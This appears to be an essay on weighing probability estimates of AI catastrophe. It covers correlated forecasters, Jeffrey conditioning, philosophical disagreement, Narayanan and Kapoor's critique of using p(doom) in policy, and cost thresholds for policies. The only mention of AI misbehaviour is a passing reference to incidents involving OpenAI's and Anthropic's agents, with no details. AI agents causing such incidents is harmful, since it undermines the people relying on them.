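- If not, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.
- The likelihood ratio is 66 / 50 = 1.32, so the listener moves from 10% to 12.8%.

If all ten members say 60%, the listener can be almost certain that the circle is alarmed. But an alarmed circle is only 1.4 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, so the listener reaches 13.5%. Hearing the other nine forecasters after the first adds less than one percentage point. If the ten had formed their opinions separately, the combined ratio would have been about 16 (1.32 to the tenth power), and the listener would have reached 64%.

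Lindley and colleagues compare combining estimates to surveying. A surveyor who takes bearings from several points can locate a place more precisely, provided each bearing adds information the others lack. Ten bearings taken with the same faulty compass will agree closely but all be wrong.

The listener therefore learns more from a second circle than from more members of the first. If researchers in another field became alarmed for their own reasons, with the same ratio of 1.4, the listener would move to about 18%. To check whether two circles are separate, the listener can ask people in both what first convinced them. If most of them name the same book, the two circles probably count as one.

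Forecasters can also become less independent without meeting. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody could wait until 2100 to score the forecasts themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that future participants may start from the published medians because they expect others to do the same. Their estimates could then converge even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

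### Jeffrey's candle

The forecaster's own position differs from the listener's. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey described someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, they give a 30% chance that it is green, 30% blue and 40% violet. Afterwards they give 70%, 25% and 5%. They have learned something, but no sentence states exactly what. "It looked green" leaves out most of what they saw, and they aren't certain that the cloth is green.

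Bayes' rule in its usual form tells people how to update on a statement they have become certain of. Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for experiences that change probabilities without making anything certain. Suppose a look at a piece of cloth changes someone's probabilities that it is green, blue or violet from 30%, 30% and 40% to 70%, 25% and 5%. They think the cloth has a 40% chance of selling tomorrow if it is green or blue, and an 80% chance if it is violet. Before the look, the chance of a sale was 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 56%. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 42%. The rule works only if the look didn't change how likely the cloth is to sell given each color.

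In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey borrows another example from Diaconis and Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. You think the two equally likely until you hear the voice, and then you are about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but you can't describe them, and you might not recognise a correct description if you read one. Jeffrey says that being unable to explain the change is not a sign of irrationality.

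Suppose years of work with AI systems have raised a forecaster's credence that alignment is very hard from 30% to 80%, but they can't say what changed their mind. They think the chance of catastrophe is 70% if alignment is very hard and 20% if it isn't. Jeffrey's rule moves their credence in catastrophe from 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. They can explain everything except how they reached the 80%, and their 60% is rational if the experience was a good guide.

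Jeffrey's rule takes the new credences in the colors as given and works out what follows. It doesn't show how anyone should respond to an experience. A person who looked at the cloth and became 70% sure it was violet because they were longing for violet curtains could apply the rule equally well.

Other people also need not adopt the forecaster's overall estimate. A listener might give catastrophe a 30% chance if alignment is very hard and 5% if it isn't, and think there is a 20% chance that it is very hard, for an overall credence of 10%. Even if they trusted the forecaster completely about alignment and raised that 20% to 80%, they would reach only 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 25%. The rest of the gap between their estimate and the forecaster's concerns what people will do about a hard problem, and experience with AI systems may not bear on that.

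Two people may also be right to learn different things from the same experience. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives the example of someone who already knows that a tablecloth is green but not how the room is lit. That person learns about the lighting from seeing the cloth, while someone who already knows about the lighting learns about the cloth. Similarly, one engineer may learn about the model from a surprising result, while another learns about the test.

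### An insight that opponents lack

Some people claim more than an experience they can't describe. They think they can see that a conclusion follows from arguments everyone has heard, although equally capable people can't see it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives an example in his 1996 essay *It Is Wrong, Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone, to Believe Anything upon Insufficient Evidence*. He believes free will is incompatible with determinism, but David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, rejected this even though he knew and understood every argument van Inwagen could offer.

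Van Inwagen's "best guess" was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked, and that it was incommunicable, because he had tried his best to convey it. He extended the idea to politics, where well-informed and careful people disagree about whether capital punishment deters crime. He was confident only that something must justify people in holding disputed views. Otherwise nobody could hold any important opinion in philosophy or politics, and he didn't want to be forced into that position.

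This modest defense gives no reason to think that van Inwagen has the insight and Lewis doesn't, and wanting to keep one's opinions isn't evidence that they are true. *Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a stronger argument on his behalf. It argues that some of philosophers' beliefs must be incommunicable, because what they can tell each other doesn't adequately explain why they disagree. But people could also disagree because some make mistakes or have different temperaments. Even if incommunicable insights exist, the argument doesn't show who has them.

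Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, replies that the opponent can say the same. He imagines two honest people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the lawn, and the other sees nobody there. Both are reasonable until they discover the disagreement. Then each knows that something has gone wrong but has no reason to think the other is at fault, so both should suspend judgment. Feldman thinks the same applies to insights. If I learn that you have one, I have evidence that there is evidence for your view, and I can't ignore it just because I experience only my own insight.

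Feldman writes about believing, denying and suspending judgment, which doesn't tell a forecaster what probability to give. The listener's calculation suggests one for someone who hears from both sides. Suppose a pessimist's 60% is seven times as probable if a catastrophe is coming, and an equally reliable sceptic's 1% is seven times as probable if it isn't. The two statements cancel, so the listener should stay at 10% rather than move to the midpoint of the two estimates, about 30%.

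The reply fully applies only when the two sides are equally well placed. If one of the people at the window had been wearing the wrong glasses, the other could have kept their belief. A forecaster who estimates 60% may have a comparable reason to hold their position, such as having tested AI systems for years while the sceptic had only read about them. The strength of their own conviction doesn't count as such a reason. They can usually state the reason, and the listener can then check it, even if the insight itself stays private.

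In the 2021 dialogues Yudkowsky, like van Inwagen, had tried hard to convey an understanding to capable people who still disagreed. Ngo and Shah could have claimed an insight of their own about where his reasoning went wrong. Unlike philosophers, who may never find out who was right about free will, forecasters can look for earlier events about which the two insights would lead to different predictions.

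### Whether governments should use such numbers

A private person may follow a friend's hunch, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not, because they owe people an explanation for restricting what they do. They think that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence, and that p(doom) deserves the same treatment. They don't object to forecasting the risk as an academic exercise or for companies' own use.

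Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to support a probability. The first is past frequency, but they think AI catastrophe is too unlike anything in the past to have one. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones happen and how much dust they would raise. There is no such theory of how technology and governments develop. The third is the forecaster's judgment, and these estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less.

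They also doubt that a good track record would help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of that forecaster's forecasts are affected, and the expected Brier score of each is worse by at most 0.0001. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference.

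A track record is a poor basis for choosing between 1% and one in a million, because events that rare will seldom appear in it either way. It is more useful for checking a forecaster who says 60%. If events they rate at 60% happen only 10% of the time, about 2 of the first 20 will occur instead of 12, which is easy to notice. It is harder to tell whether a record on other subjects carries over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that an excellent election forecaster who announced an alien landing without evidence wouldn't persuade them.

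Officials may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, and that policymakers take away only the vague fear.

The obvious reply is that a government that decides against a restriction because nobody can estimate the risk has still made a decision, and that decision is sensible only if the risk is low enough or the restriction harmful enough. A reader who commented on the essay made a similar point, asking how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

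Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom. This principle is reasonable, but van Inwagen's example shows how far it could reach. They say that the state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but beliefs about deterrence are also controversial, and governments act on them all the time. A workable version would require governments to publish their reasons, but not to convince everyone.

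### Acting on a range

Governments can choose a policy without an exact probability if they know whether the risk is high enough to justify the cost. For some policies, almost any estimate gives the same answer. The table uses invented figures and sets the loss from a catastrophe at 100,000 units. A policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe without it, multiplied by the share of the risk it removes and by the loss, exceeds the cost.

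| Policy | Cost in units | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Outsiders must test the most capable systems | 100 | 5% | 2% |
| All companies stop building more capable systems | 15,000 | 50% | 30% |

A listener whose calculation gave anything from 13% to 44% should support reporting and testing. Whether they should also support stopping development depends on the figure, because stopping makes sense at 44% but not at 13%. The median expert in the 2022 tournament, at 3%, would support reporting and testing, but the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, would support only reporting.

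Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. On that assumption, every threshold in the table would fall to nearly zero, and any policy that slightly reduced the risk would pass, however much it cost. Governments could avoid this by capping the loss they count, but they would have to justify the cap.

Nobody knows what share of the risk a policy would remove, either. Another reader of the essay pointed out that policy depends on what an intervention would change, while a p(doom) reflects both the danger and people's efforts to prevent it. Someone who is sure that we'll deflect any large asteroid may put the chance of an impact near zero, but that is no reason to close the asteroid program. For AI it is hard even to define "no prevention", because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.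 A forecaster who says 60% should therefore also give the figure with and without the policy under discussion. If both figures are 60%, the forecast gives no reason to adopt the policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should act. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Incident reporting might qualify, since it would also reveal ordinary failures. The first reader wanted policies to be good enough if the risk is high as well, because a rule that helps a little when the risk is low may be nearly useless when it is high.

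### What has changed since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted any of the tournament's estimates should trust the superforecasters' over the AI experts'. The scores published in 2025 weaken that advice, because the experts had predicted AI progress more accurately, but accuracy on near-term questions hardly helps to settle who is right about extinction. This also limits their suggestion that governments rely on forecasts of AI milestones instead. Officials can use those forecasts to judge how soon capable systems may arrive, but not whether people will lose control of them.

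In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argued for resilience, meaning that society should prepare to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure. In September 2026, Shendruk cited their objection to p(doom) estimates against Hubinger's estimate. By then, officials could also examine the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

### Asking forecasters to show their grounds

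Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish a clear account of the process and evidence behind each estimate. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing this, although they found the forecasters' reasons unconvincing. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an overall estimate.

Many people who work on AI risk already accept a similar norm, reasoning transparency. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, published a guide to it in 2017. Under this norm, authors should say how confident they are in each important claim, what kind of support they have for it, and which considerations matter most to the conclusion. The support may be a careful study, an expert's opinion or just a general impression, as long as the author says which.

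A forecaster with tacit grounds can follow this norm. They can't describe the intuition, but they can label it, say which part of the forecast depends on it and give the figure they would use without it. In the earlier example, the forecaster would report that their 60% estimate depends on an 80% credence that alignment is very hard, that this credence was 30% before they worked with AI systems, and that they can't explain the change. An official could then ask other people with similar experience the same question, without telling them the forecaster's answer.

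An unexplained estimate can also justify spending money to find out more. Suppose a respected engineer is worried about a training method but can't explain why. A government would need much better grounds to ban the method, but it could reasonably pay a second team to test it, because the test is cheap and might support the engineer's worry with evidence that everyone can examine.
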